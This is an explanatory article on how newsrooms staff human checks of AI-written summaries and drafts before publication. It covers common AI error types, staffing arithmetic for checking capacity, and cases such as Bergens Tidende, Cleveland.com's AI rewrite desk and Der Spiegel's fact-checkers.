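# Staffing human checks of AI output before publication

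## What checking AI output before publication involves

Checking AI output before publication means examining text that an AI model has written or altered, then approving, correcting or rejecting it. News organisations do this for article summaries, headlines, translations and drafts of whole stories. The person who examines an item is a checker, and an organisation's checkers make up its verification desk, even if they are not a separate team. At a small newspaper, the desk may be one reporter and one editor who check AI text between other tasks.

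Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, and almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content. The New York Times, however, has been testing AI-written summaries in its site search. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk*, citing the news site Semafor, called this the newsroom's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor checks before publication. The newspaper's union wants its contract to require human control.

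### One summary, from source text to correction

A simple example is a short AI-written summary at the top of a news article, which involves three groups of staff. The domain editor knows the article's subject and is responsible for its content. Ethics staff, such as standards editors and responsible-AI leads, set and interpret the rules for using AI. Technologists, meaning engineers and product managers, build, buy, test and run the tools. Job titles vary widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* drew on a standards editor at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the head of product at Reuters and the head of newsroom AI and data at the Wall Street Journal. In a small newsroom, one editor may fill all three roles.

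Checking starts with a finished article. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that journalists at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day and that the paper does not currently permit AI to write them. (Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre that Trattner directs.) The domain editor makes sure that the article is right, because checkers will compare the summary with it. Ethics staff should already have decided whether the tool may summarise this kind of article. Patron (2026), in the opinion piece *KI i redaksjonen*, recommends a register with one line for each use of AI. A line for each product would be too coarse, because the same model may be harmless for suggesting headlines and risky for summarising a court judgment. Technologists test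 the tool on the newsroom's own articles, ideally again after every change to the model. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, Vold (2026) and a colleague at the small Norwegian paper Fjell-Ljom concede that the paper has tested AI on hundreds of stories but has not yet built tests that it can rerun.

The next step is to produce the draft. The Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences* describes how, at the broadcaster NRK in 2024, a journalist copied an article's web address into an in-house tool, which returned a bullet-point summary and three suggested headlines. Technologists choose the model, write its instructions and can add automatic tests before a person sees anything. Norway's largest newspaper, VG, runs such tests on the headlines and search terms that a model suggests for its roughly 200 new articles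 a day. A second model checks the first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that share the system, Trattner found. Ethics staff decide what the tool may never receive, such as unpublished material or details that could identify a source. The domain editor defines what makes a good summary, which technologists may not know. Phoebe Connelly, who worked on the Washington Post's question-answering tool, recalled that some of its builders had never heard of the "inverted pyramid", the convention of putting the most important facts first.

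Then someone checks the draft against the article. NRK told its journalists to review summaries line by line. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter who wrote the story checks first, then an editor does. Ethics staff rarely see individual items at this point, but they can advise on doubtful ones. Technologists influence the check by how they design the screen, since a checker is more likely to consult a source passage if it is beside the draft. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible-AI officer at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute, "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets".

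Sign-off is separate from checking whether the text is right, even when the same person does both within a minute. It means that a named person or organisation accepts editorial responsibility for what appears. The domain editor normally signs off, and ethics staff decide which items need someone more senior. Fjell-Ljom has one fixed rule on this, which is that AI never makes the editorial decision. Technologists can make the publishing system hold an item until a person approves it, and record who approved it. The record also has legal uses, because the European Union's AI Act exempts text from its disclosure duty if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

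To publish an approved summary, NRK's journalists pasted it into the publishing system, above a label that described it as made by an OpenAI service and reviewed by journalists. Ethics staff decide the wording of such labels, and technologists implement them. The domain editor can still withdraw the summary. Journalists at the financial news company Bloomberg can remove an AI summary before or after publication, according to a spokesperson's statement in The Washington Times (2025).

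The last step is correction. If a tool has dropped a qualification once, it may have done so in many other articles, so Patron recommends that the newsroom look for repeats, add the faulty example to its test set and notify the vendor. The domain editor corrects the article, technologists rerun the test, and ethics staff can judge whether the tool should still be used for the task. Patron also recommends sending the desk a short message about what went wrong and what staff must now check by hand, and considers this more useful than another guideline.

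### What the checker is looking for

In a study of AI mistakes in news, journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four consumer chatbots, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (European Broadcasting Union [EBU], 2025). The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (BBC and EBU, 2025) catalogues these mistakes in detail. Five types matter most for someone checking a summary.

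**Invented facts or quotes** have no basis in the source. Asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity produced two quotes, one from a union and one from the city council, that did not appear in the sources it cited. When Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times contained quotes although the minutes had none. The content was not exactly wrong, so a checker who only considered whether it was plausible would have missed the invented quotes. Searching the source for the exact words catches them. Staff at a Cleveland newsroom that runs an AI rewrite desk told Columbia Journalism Review that quotes are what AI is most likely to get wrong, but that no error of this sort had reached publication there. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covers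 AI, lost a job after publishing quotes that an AI had made up.

**Wrong attribution** means crediting real words or views to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the source it cited had the right name. These errors are hard to spot from the summary alone, because the quote is genuine and the speaker is plausible.

**Lost context** means that the AI repeats a statement without the qualification that made it accurate. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge, so the proportion was 25 out of 29. Patron gives a hypothetical example with worse consequences, in which a summary says a man "was convicted" when the judgment is under appeal.

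**Omission** means leaving out a fact or viewpoint altogether. For example, Copilot drew on an article about a Czech radio debate between two people and relayed only one side. The toolkit groups omission with lost context, but a checker can find lost context by comparing a sentence in the output with the source. To find an omission, the checker has to know the source already or read it in full, because no sentence in the output shows that something is missing.

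**Inserted opinion** is a judgement that the source did not make. ChatGPT described Donald Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A related fault is presenting a source's opinion as fact, as when Copilot repeated a politician's praise of NATO in its own voice.

In the EBU study, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. *How artificial intelligence misrepresents the news. PBC analysis* (Markowska, 2026) reported similar figures of 46%, 27% and 19% from a Polish replication. These rates should not be applied to newsroom summaries, because the chatbots answered open questions from material they had found themselves, while a summariser works from one finished article. The EBU answers also date from mid-2025. In an estimate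 given to Trattner, the development editor at Bergens Tidende said that perhaps one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point and "almost never" for invented content.

An AI summary of a correct article can still be wrong. Bloomberg had to correct at least three dozen AI summaries in the first three months of 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported the timing of new car tariffs, but the summary gave the wrong date for a broader tariff measure.

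### How many errors get through, and how many checkers it takes

Two pieces of arithmetic connect these errors to staffing. The first gives the number of faulty items that readers will see:

published errors = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Volume is the number of AI items in a given period. The error rate is the share of those items that contain a mistake before checking, and the detection rate is the share of those mistakes that the check catches. Detection depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

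The second is a condition. An organisation can check everything at the depth it requires only if:

volume × minutes per item ≤ review capacity

Review capacity is the checking time available in the same period.

Suppose a newsroom produces 200 AI items a day, with an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%. Twenty items contain a mistake, the checkers catch 16, and the newsroom publishes the other 4. If each check takes 4 minutes, checking all 200 takes 800 minutes. If each checker has five productive hours (300 minutes) a day, the newsroom needs 2.67 checkers, which in practice means three. Three checkers have 900 minutes between them, enough to check another 25 items.

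Halving the error rate to 5% or raising detection to 90% would cut published errors from 4 to 2 a day, but neither would save checking time as long as people still read every item. Doubling the volume to 400 items a day would increase the work to 1,600 minutes and require six checkers. If the newsroom kept three, each item would get 2.25 minutes instead of 4, too little for the depth of checking the newsroom had set. If detection then fell to 60%, 16 faulty items a day would reach readers, four times as many as before.

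The first formula also helps interpret claims about quality. Bloomberg said that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. In the example, 98% of published items are sound, but the newsroom still publishes about 1,460 faulty items a year. The formula also counts a clumsy phrase the same as a false report of a conviction, so a newsroom that relies on the average alone could miss that a tool fails mainly on the few stories where errors do the most harm.

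### How common formal arrangements are

Many newsrooms have little formal structure for this work. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026 for the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Of the 365 that answered the question on AI representation, 57% had none in the newsroom, as 34% had no dedicated AI lead and 23% left AI to executives outside editorial. Another 22% had AI roles embedded in the editorial team, and most of the rest had a support role that builds tools on request. The survey also found that 61% of newsrooms offered no formal training programme for new skills.

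These figures describe who has authority over AI, so they are only an indirect guide to checking. A newsroom with no AI lead may still have an editor who reads every summary. The survey's respondents came through email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, and 43% of them were in Europe, so they are not a random sample of the world's newsrooms. The results suggest few newsrooms let AI run unattended, since fully autonomous use stood at 4% or below in every type of work except transcription and translation, where it reached 10%. Many newsrooms seem to lack a person whose job includes asking how well the checks work. The most common measure of success with AI was time saved, cited by 42%.

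The Reuters Institute describes three approaches to governing AI but doesn't estimate how many organisations follow each. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a formal policy, often because nobody has time to write one. Others begin with guidelines or principles, then add committees drawn from several departments and have a person check AI-generated content. Some larger broadcasters, including the BBC, Finland's Yle and Czech Television, have appointed responsible-AI leads or teams. The BBC's team handles risk, policy and evaluation for the whole organisation, while a separate Editorial Policy unit is responsible for the editorial principles.

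Even a well-staffed organisation has to decide who should read what. There are four main views:

- The reporter and the domain editor should do the checking, because they already know what a correct version looks like.
- A dedicated desk of trained specialists should do it, because checking AI text is a skill that busy reporters and editors have little time to develop.
- Automated checks should examine everything first, so that people can spend their time on the items that fail or carry the most risk.
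- Organisations should limit how much AI text they ask anyone to check, as the Indian news site Scroll has done, because tired people miss mistakes.

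## The case for checking by the reporter and editor who know the material

The main argument for leaving summary checks to the reporter and the domain editor is that they already know what a correct summary would contain. The reporter has just written the article, and the editor has already read it. Any other colleague would have to read the article before comparing the summary against it, which would take four minutes for an 800-word article at 200 words a minute.

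Knowing the material should also make the check more reliable. Someone who already knows the article will notice omissions most easily. The reporter also knows things that may not be in the article, such as why it describes a suspect only vaguely or how sure a source was of a figure. As long as AI only condenses what reporters write, review capacity grows with volume too, because every extra article comes with someone who can check its summary.

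### Bergens Tidende

The most detailed example is Bergens Tidende, where AI writes short versions of the 15 to 20 stories that reporters publish each day. The reporter checks each short version, and then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor gave Trattner estimates of how long each step takes. The table adds them up, and its last row assumes that an editor would take as long to check a hand-written version as an AI one.

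| Task | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI version | a few seconds | 2 minutes |
| Editor checks the AI version | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Both checks together | just over 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Reporter writes a version by hand | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reporter writes by hand and an editor checks | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |

Across the whole range of estimates, the reporter spends less time checking than writing. If an editor would also read a version the reporter wrote, the editor's time is the same either way, and the paper saves between one and almost five minutes per story, or between 15 and almost 100 minutes a day. If the reporter's version could be published without an editor reading it, the AI version might save almost four minutes or take one minute longer. These extremes are unlikely, because they pair the slowest checks with the fastest writing, or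 the fastest checks with the slowest writing, and a complicated story probably takes longer both to summarise and to check. The first, more favourable comparison is fairer, because reporters can also drop a qualification when they shorten their own work, which gives an editor good reason to read their versions too.

Repairs add little work. If one in ten short versions needs fixing, reporters have roughly two a day to repair. Even if they rewrote each one from scratch by hand, the extra work would average 18 to 30 seconds per story. Most fixes should take less time, since clumsy grammar is quick to correct. The reporter is also the natural person to spot a missed main point, because at Bergens Tidende the test is what the reporter considers most important.

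These times are all one editor's estimates, and none of the three news organisations that Trattner asked had measured the cost of a check. Trattner is also not a neutral observer, given the funding from Schibsted and Bergens Tidende and a disclosed grant application in preparation with Fjell-Ljom, which contributed to the article. The estimates are plausible, but a newsroom could replace them with measurements by timing its checks of short versions for a week.

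The case is stronger evidence that the check is quick than that it is reliable. As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a short version. However, its development editor thinks the AI almost never invents anything, so critical mistakes might be rare even if nobody checked. To calculate what share of mistakes the check catches, the paper would need to know how many its reporters and editors missed.

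It is also unclear how much of the good record is due to the checkers. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general, whereas the development editor meant summaries of articles that a reporter had just finished. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a checker who knows the material may spot the remaining ones faster, but cannot separate the two effects. The difference matters for staffing because, if the narrow task explains most of the record, someone who had never seen the story could check its summary almost as well, only more slowly. A newsroom could test this by adding known mistakes to some summaries, then giving the same set to the reporters who wrote the articles and to colleagues who had not read them.

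Fjell-Ljom had more trouble with AI, which it also used on documents its own staff had not written, such as the minutes of meetings. Besides inventing quotes, the models mixed up dates and sums of money, lost important context and drew firmer conclusions than the sources supported, according to Vold and a colleague. A reporter who has not read the minutes is no better prepared to catch such errors than any other checker. This fits the argument for checking by people who know the material, but Fjell-Ljom isn't directly comparable with Bergens Tidende, because it tried AI on a wider range of tasks and the models it now runs on its own machine are not always as strong as commercial ones. Its editors blame the errors on unclear tasks, missing context and a failure to decide where a person must check.

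### When the checker did not do the original work

In offices, the person who has to check AI text is often a colleague who receives it. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) call AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance "workslop". Their research, a joint project of Stanford University's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp, surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale*. About 40% of it came from colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff to managers, and 16% went from managers to staff. Each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

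Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that people spent about 20 minutes more on each instance than they would have if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, the recipient would have spent around an hour and a half of those two hours on the item anyway.

Another widely quoted figure comes from a survey for Workday, a business software company, which announced that companies lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves to fixing low-quality output (Workday, 2026). The full report, *Beyond Productivity*, puts the share at 37%. The survey, conducted in November 2025, covered 3,200 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million, half of them managers at director level or above. They estimated how much time AI saved them each week on their own tasks, and how long they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they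 had received from others. Analysts took the midpoint of each range that respondents chose, then divided the total time spent fixing by the total time saved.

Workday's 37% covers work "received from others", so it describes the situation that supporters of checking by the author want to avoid, where one person produces the text and another has to repair it. But the calculation leaves out the time people spend checking AI text about their own work, so the survey can't show that such checks take less time. The workslop survey can't show this either, because it also asked about work that people had received.

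Neither survey is directly comparable with Bergens Tidende, as Trattner acknowledges. A report or slide deck can contain many claims from sources that the recipient has never seen, while a short version condenses one article. The two hours apply only to items that the recipient already considered bad, whereas the Norwegian estimates cover every short version. A reporter can also discard a bad short version and write another in five minutes, but the recipient of a bad report may have to redo a day's research or send it back.

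Comparing Bergens Tidende's estimates directly with Workday's 37% would be misleading because the two cover different work. At the midpoints of the newspaper's estimates, its two checks take about two and a half minutes and replace four minutes of writing, so they use more than 60% of the time saved. Almost all of that is routine checking, including an editor's look that the paper might want anyway, while Workday counted only the work of dealing with poor output.

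All these figures also come from people's own estimates. Someone who has just struggled with a confusing report may overestimate how long it took, and an editor who is happy with a tool may underestimate the time spent checking it. Another reason for caution is that BetterUp and Workday both sell products that they present as a way to get more out of AI. The surveys do support the more modest claim that AI text can shift a large amount of work onto people who had no part in producing it.

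### Leaving the decision to thousands of staff

The BBC bases its argument more on judgement than on speed. James Fletcher, who leads its work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions every day "about reasonably significant risks". Fletcher said they mostly decide alone and mostly get it right, and can ask a central team for support. Fletcher wants to extend this model to AI. By this reasoning, a producer who can already decide whether an allegation is fair to broadcast can also decide whether an AI summary of it is fair, and a central team could never review that many decisions.

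The model depends on staff knowing the rules and recognising when they need help. In Norway, one in four journalists did not know whether their workplace had guidelines for AI, according to Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) in *Redaktører og journalister lever i to ulike KI-virkeligheter*. The survey covered 849 journalists and editors, and researchers at Kristiania University College also interviewed people in six newsrooms for the foundation Fritt Ord. According to Fritt Ord's *KI effektiviserer redaksjonene, men redaktører og journalister frykter for inntektene og troverdigheten*, 57% of journalists used AI daily at work, and 88% of editors were positive about its use in the media, compared with 64% of journalists. Editors who are keen on AI may therefore overestimate how ready their staff are to make these decisions alone.

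Supporters can reasonably reply that this is a failure of communication that a newsroom can fix without moving the checks elsewhere, since a separate desk would need clear rules too. Some AI errors are a harder problem for them because nothing looks wrong. A producer usually knows when an allegation is legally risky and can call for advice, but a summary that has lost one qualification can look ordinary, so nobody thinks to ask for advice about it.

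Some faults are also impossible to see in any single item. Fletcher's example is a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones, which someone could detect by analysing 10,000 texts. Even a newsroom that leaves individual checks to reporters therefore needs someone to look for patterns across its output. At the BBC, that work would suit the central team, which already includes evaluation and data science.

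### What authors miss

Reporters can miss errors when they check summaries of their own stories. If the reporter got a date wrong in the article, a summary that repeats the wrong date will still match the article. The reporter may also miss a fault that the AI introduced because they already know the story. In Patron's example of the conviction under appeal, the reporter may mentally fill in the missing words without noticing that they are missing, but a reader has only the summary.

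One reply is that the reporter did not write the summary, and so should find it easier to criticise than their own prose. Aftenposten, another Schibsted newspaper, encourages this attitude by telling staff to treat AI material as they treat other sources, critically and with curiosity. The other reply is that an editor reads the summary as well. Experiments would have to show how much a second checker adds, but the times at Bergens Tidende suggest a limit, because an editor cannot reread a long article and compare it with the summary in a minute or two. Unless the editor already knows the story, this check mainly tests whether the summary makes sense by itself. It could still expose a confusing sentence, but probably not the omission of an appeal.

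The reporter's advantage also has limits. A reporter may remember little of a story from last year when the paper decides to summarise its archive, and one who cannot read Polish cannot check a Polish translation, however well they know the original. AI drafting is a harder case because reporters may have done the interview themselves, but they have not yet decided what matters most or tested each claim while writing it down. About a fifth of the Norwegian respondents use AI to draft stories, and in interviews, journalists at local and regional newsrooms described using it to write drafts from audio recordings.

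Checks may get worse over time if AI takes over more of the work that teaches reporters their subject. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examines how journalists and editors at NRK, TV2, VG and Dagbladet used AI around Norway's 2025 parliamentary election. It describes a structural weakness in which newsrooms rely on human expertise to catch AI errors, while using AI may erode that expertise. The study is qualitative and identifies a risk, so it doesn't establish how fast skills decline. Bergens Tidende handles this risk well for now because its reporters still write all their own stories before checking the summaries. If the paper let AI write the stories too, its estimate that a check takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes would no longer apply.

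### The load on middle editors

Reporters share the checking between them, but the editors' part falls on fewer people. Annika Ruoranen, a consultant and former responsible-AI lead at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, told the Reuters Institute, "That middle manager level is super packed". She said these editors were already busy with daily tasks and the quality of stories when she had to ask them to take care of AI governance as well.

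At Bergens Tidende, the checks are a small part of this load. At one or two minutes for each of 15 to 20 stories, they take all its editors together 15 to 40 minutes a day. VG publishes about 200 articles a day, so the same check would take 200 to 400 minutes there, and 400 minutes is more than one person's five productive hours. VG's automated check comes first, and whether an editor looks at the suggestions after the journalist depends on how each newsroom is set up.

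A newsroom that takes this approach can reduce the load on its editors by separating the two jobs that Ruoranen's editors had to combine. Ethics staff and technologists could keep the register of AI uses, run the tests and organise training, so the domain editor would only have to judge the content. The BBC divides the work in a similar way, but a small paper may not have the money to do so. A cheaper option is to have editors check only the stories where a mistake would do serious harm and let reporters approve the rest. But then only the reporter would check most summaries, and nobody else could notice what the reporter had missed.

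## The case for a dedicated desk and specialist staff

In April 2026, reporters at The Sacramento Bee in California checked an AI-written version of their own story and missed a serious mistake. The paper's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite staff articles for different audiences and requires the original reporters to review each new version. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that a sentence about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress mixed up the experiences of different women. A McClatchy executive described the problem more mildly, saying an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction.

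Setty suggests that the reporters may have missed the mistake because the tool had added to their workload. A dedicated desk would give the check to someone with no story of their own to finish. That person would also learn faster how the tool fails. If three reporters each send the desk four stories a day, it sees 240 drafts in a month of 20 working days, while each reporter sees 80. The desk can apply one standard to all of them, whereas three reporters might disagree about how far a model may tidy up a quote. A checker who did not report the story is also less likely to fill in a missing qualification from memory.

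The Bee's mistake doesn't prove that a separate checker would have done better. Someone new to the story could have found it harder to tell four anonymous accounts apart, and might have caught the mix-up only by comparing the sentence with the original article.

### The Cleveland rewrite desk

The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio, known online as Cleveland.com, has a newsroom of 71 people, down from about 400 in the late 1990s. Its editor, Chris Quinn, introduced AI tools that search local government websites for story leads and help with first drafts. The tools produced more stories than the newsroom expected, so reporters spent more time typing than ever, according to *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) in Columbia Journalism Review.

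In October 2025, Quinn advertised for someone to run an AI version of the old newspaper rewrite desk, where staff turned notes phoned in by reporters into finished stories. The listing, for an AI Rewrite Specialist, offered $65,000 to $70,000 a year. The specialist would use AI to draft stories from notes, transcripts and recordings, edit the drafts for fairness, accuracy and style, and keep improving the prompts and the workflow. Quinn hired Joshua Newman, who had covered the University of Texas for a news site in Austin. By mid-January 2026, Newman was using an in-house version of ChatGPT from the paper's parent company, Advance Local, to work on stories.

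Each story starts with a reporter, who gathers the facts, types up notes and quotes, and sends them to Newman. Newman prompts the AI for a full draft, reviews it and returns it to the reporter for a final review before publication (Oremus and Nover, 2026, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*). Newman and the reporter both check the quotes, where the AI most often goes wrong. Quinn wrote in a letter to readers, "Reporters get the final say" (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*). Hannah Drown, a reporter who used the desk for a 600-word article on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, said that the reporter still outlines the story and decides what the news is.

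The byline depends on how much the reporter contributed. Reporters who did the reporting get the sole byline, even if AI wrote the draft. If they did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript, they share the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn told CJR that AI is a tool like Microsoft Excel, which the paper never disclosed using. Readers therefore can't tell from the byline alone which stories went through the desk, and neither kind of byline includes the specialist who checked the draft.

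Stories with the shared byline also carry a note that staff reviewed them, but readers can't tell much from such a note about how careful the review was. Kennedy cites an AI-generated analysis in The Baltimore Sun that carried a similar note but twice called Donald Trump the "former president" during his second term.

Quinn says the desk gives each reporter an extra day a week for reporting. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees Newman, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and spend the extra day in the field. But Quinn also told Oremus and Nover that reporters in three suburban counties, where the paper mostly uses the desk, are now expected to file four stories a day. It isn't clear how this fits with the accounts of an extra day. If four a day is more than they filed before, the additional stories would take up some of the time they save.

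The accuracy record also comes from the newsroom itself. When Atassi told CJR that no errors had reached publication, Newman had been using the tool for only about six weeks. The claim can cover only errors that someone noticed, and no outside audit of the desk appears to exist. Later coverage has been about other uses of AI. In April 2026, Alex Mahadevan reported in Poynter's daily newsletter that Cleveland.com had begun posting AI-generated videos without disclosing how they were made. Quinn defended the videos by saying the paper lacked the resources to make them any other way.

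Four current and former journalists at the paper told Oremus and Nover anonymously that its growing reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails, although the paper claimed to edit and fact-check them thoroughly. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Both accounts could be accurate, since two people can review a draft without either spending long on it. Timing the reviews would help settle the disagreement.

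Other critics object to taking writing away from reporters. Kennedy, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, accepts the method for a house fire or a court hearing but not for stories that draw on many interviews, because writing is how a reporter makes sense of them. A commenter on Kennedy's post argued that reporters and editors often first see the holes in a story while writing it. If so, the Cleveland method removes an informal check before adding two formal ones. Newman can ask about a gap in the notes, but has to notice it without having been there. Quinn answers that people still write most of the paper's in-depth stories, and that the experiment is partly meant to find out when a story is too complex for the desk.

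### Der Spiegel's fact-checking department

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has had fact-checkers since the 1950s. Their department, Dokumentation, had 70 people in 2017, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team*. A more recent profile, *Der Spiegel*, in a database of media owners, lists around 60 fact-checkers and an editorial team of about 500. The profile is undated but uses circulation figures from 2023. Dokumentation developed to check text by human journalists, so it is better evidence of what a permanent desk can do than of how well one catches AI errors.

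The department is separate from the newsroom, as the magazine's AI director, Ole Reissmann, explained in WAN-IFRA's *Meet the AI leaders* (2024). Its checkers specialise in subjects that match the magazine's desks, such as politics, science and sport. They often supply research while a journalist is still working on an article, then check the finished manuscript, using an in-house archive of more than 100 million press articles. When they have only about 30 minutes to check an online story, they concentrate on names, dates, quotations and whether the sources are trustworthy.

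Hauke Janssen, then head of the department, told Digiday that in 2008 a University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue. That shows how much specialists can change in the work of professional journalists. The count leaves out whatever the department missed, so it is not a detection rate, and it doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones.

Dokumentation also failed to stop Claas Relotius, a renowned reporter who falsified or invented material in numerous articles before the fraud came to light in late 2018. Der Spiegel then appointed a commission, which had to look for systemic causes in both Dokumentation and the newsroom. A fact-checker can look up a town's population but may be unable to confirm what a stranger told a reporter in private. Cleveland's specialist has a similar problem, because a draft can match the reporter's notes even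 when the notes are wrong.

Even with a department of this size, Der Spiegel cannot check every article it publishes. Its fact-checkers have therefore experimented with an AI tool, which the Online News Association's *Case Study* describes. A checker pastes in an article, and a language model picks out statements that need verification, such as names, dates and locations. AI agents compare each statement with the model's knowledge and with web searches, then give it a confidence score. The checkers investigate the statements with low scores.

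The tool was still in beta at the time of the case study, apparently late 2024. The prototype lacked some of these steps, as well as a planned search of Der Spiegel's own archive. It is unclear whether the magazine has since released the tool more widely. The magazine also has to make sure the tool meets data-protection and security rules before using it on exclusive or confidential research.

### Staff who check systems instead of items

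Newman and Der Spiegel's fact-checkers examine individual items. Responsible-AI staff assess whether the organisation should use a tool at all and for which tasks, and they check its output for faults that no single item would reveal. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that checking the whole output for patterns will be increasingly necessary as generative AI improves.

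James Fletcher's Responsible AI team at the BBC does this kind of work. Fletcher is responsible for governing how the BBC develops, uses and buys AI, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *James Fletcher*. The team has three pillars:

- **Governance and risk.** Under the BBC's *Responsible AI policy*, staff with a new use for AI must follow a checklist or a guide to the particular tool, which determines when they have to seek advice. The BBC's *Guidance* on AI also requires them to refer proposals to a senior editorial figure, who should consult Editorial Policy. That unit can pass questions on to an AI Risk Advisory Group, especially if they are not editorial.
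- **Principles and policy.** Fletcher's team is meant to ensure that AI does not undermine the BBC's editorial principles. Employees who use, develop or buy AI, or oversee others, must complete training modules.
- **Evaluation and data science.** These skills allow an organisation to measure faults across thousands of texts, such as the translation tool that favours male pronouns.

These procedures don't require the team to read each item before publication, and they depend on staff following them. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) drew on 22 expert interviews at the BBC in late 2023 and found a gap between the BBC's principles on transparency and explainability and its practice. The study left out generative AI because the BBC had told staff at the time not to use tools such as ChatGPT for work, so the gap may have changed since.

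Czech Television gave a similar role to one person in January 2026, when it made Veronika Macurova Krizova its first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer, in charge of governance, AI literacy and ethical adoption. Krizova also wants to find practical ways for journalists to protect themselves against synthetic media and social engineering, which tricks people into revealing information or granting access. Two months earlier, Alena Obermann Müllerová had become director of a new division for strategy and AI, according to Czech Television's *Alena Obermann Müllerová*.

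A small organisation can check systems without creating a post for it. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, evaluates its chatbot for migrants every two weeks and has negotiated regular automated tests with the vendor.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. Tests might show that a tool invents a quote in 2% of drafts, but someone still has to check today's draft for one. If checkers record every error they find, technologists can use the records to improve the tool, and ethics staff can use them to argue for changing it or, if they have the power, to stop its use.

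### Cost, delay and distance from the story

Quinn's extra reporting day gives a rough way to estimate whether a desk saves staff time. A full-time specialist works five days a week, so the desk saves time only if more than five reporters each gain a day a week. With three reporters, it would use two more days a week than it frees. An editor may still think the desk worthwhile, because the reporters spend the extra time meeting sources, but the newsroom would need more staff time to produce the same number of stories.

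A department like Der Spiegel's is far more expensive. The magazine has roughly one fact-checker for every eight members of its editorial team. At that ratio, a newsroom of 71 would need eight or nine, and eight people on the lowest salary in the Cleveland listing would cost $520,000 a year before benefits.

A small desk can also hold up publication. Suppose one specialist has 300 productive minutes a day for 12 stories, or 25 minutes each. If three reporters file at the same time, the last one waits 75 minutes for a draft and then has to review it. When the specialist is ill, the newsroom has to publish without that check, find another editor or wait.

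The specialist's distance from the story is both a strength and a weakness. Newman came from Texas and could not be expected to know which land dispute matters most in a rural Ohio county. The reporter's final review helps, but it means reporters still have to do some checking themselves. The specialist also isn't fully independent, because Newman writes the prompt and edits the draft before judging whether it is right. Der Spiegel's checkers may have a milder version of this problem when they check articles they helped research. A newsroom could have one person prompt the AI and another check the result, but that would take more staff.

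Reporters may also check less carefully because they know a desk exists. Suppose a reporter and a specialist would each catch 60% of mistakes, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and catch 84%. If the reporter relies on the desk and catches only 20%, together they catch 68%, which is still better than a careful reporter alone. But if the specialist also relaxes, because the reporter has the final say, and catches only 40%, together they catch 52%. The newsroom would then be paying for a second check and publishing more errors than it would with one careful reporter.

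These rates are hypothetical, and real pairs would probably do somewhat worse, because some mistakes are hard for anyone to spot. A newsroom could measure the effect by seeding drafts with known errors and removing them before publication. It would need to record what each person catches and compare the reporters' results with those of reporters who know nobody else will check.

### Whom to hire

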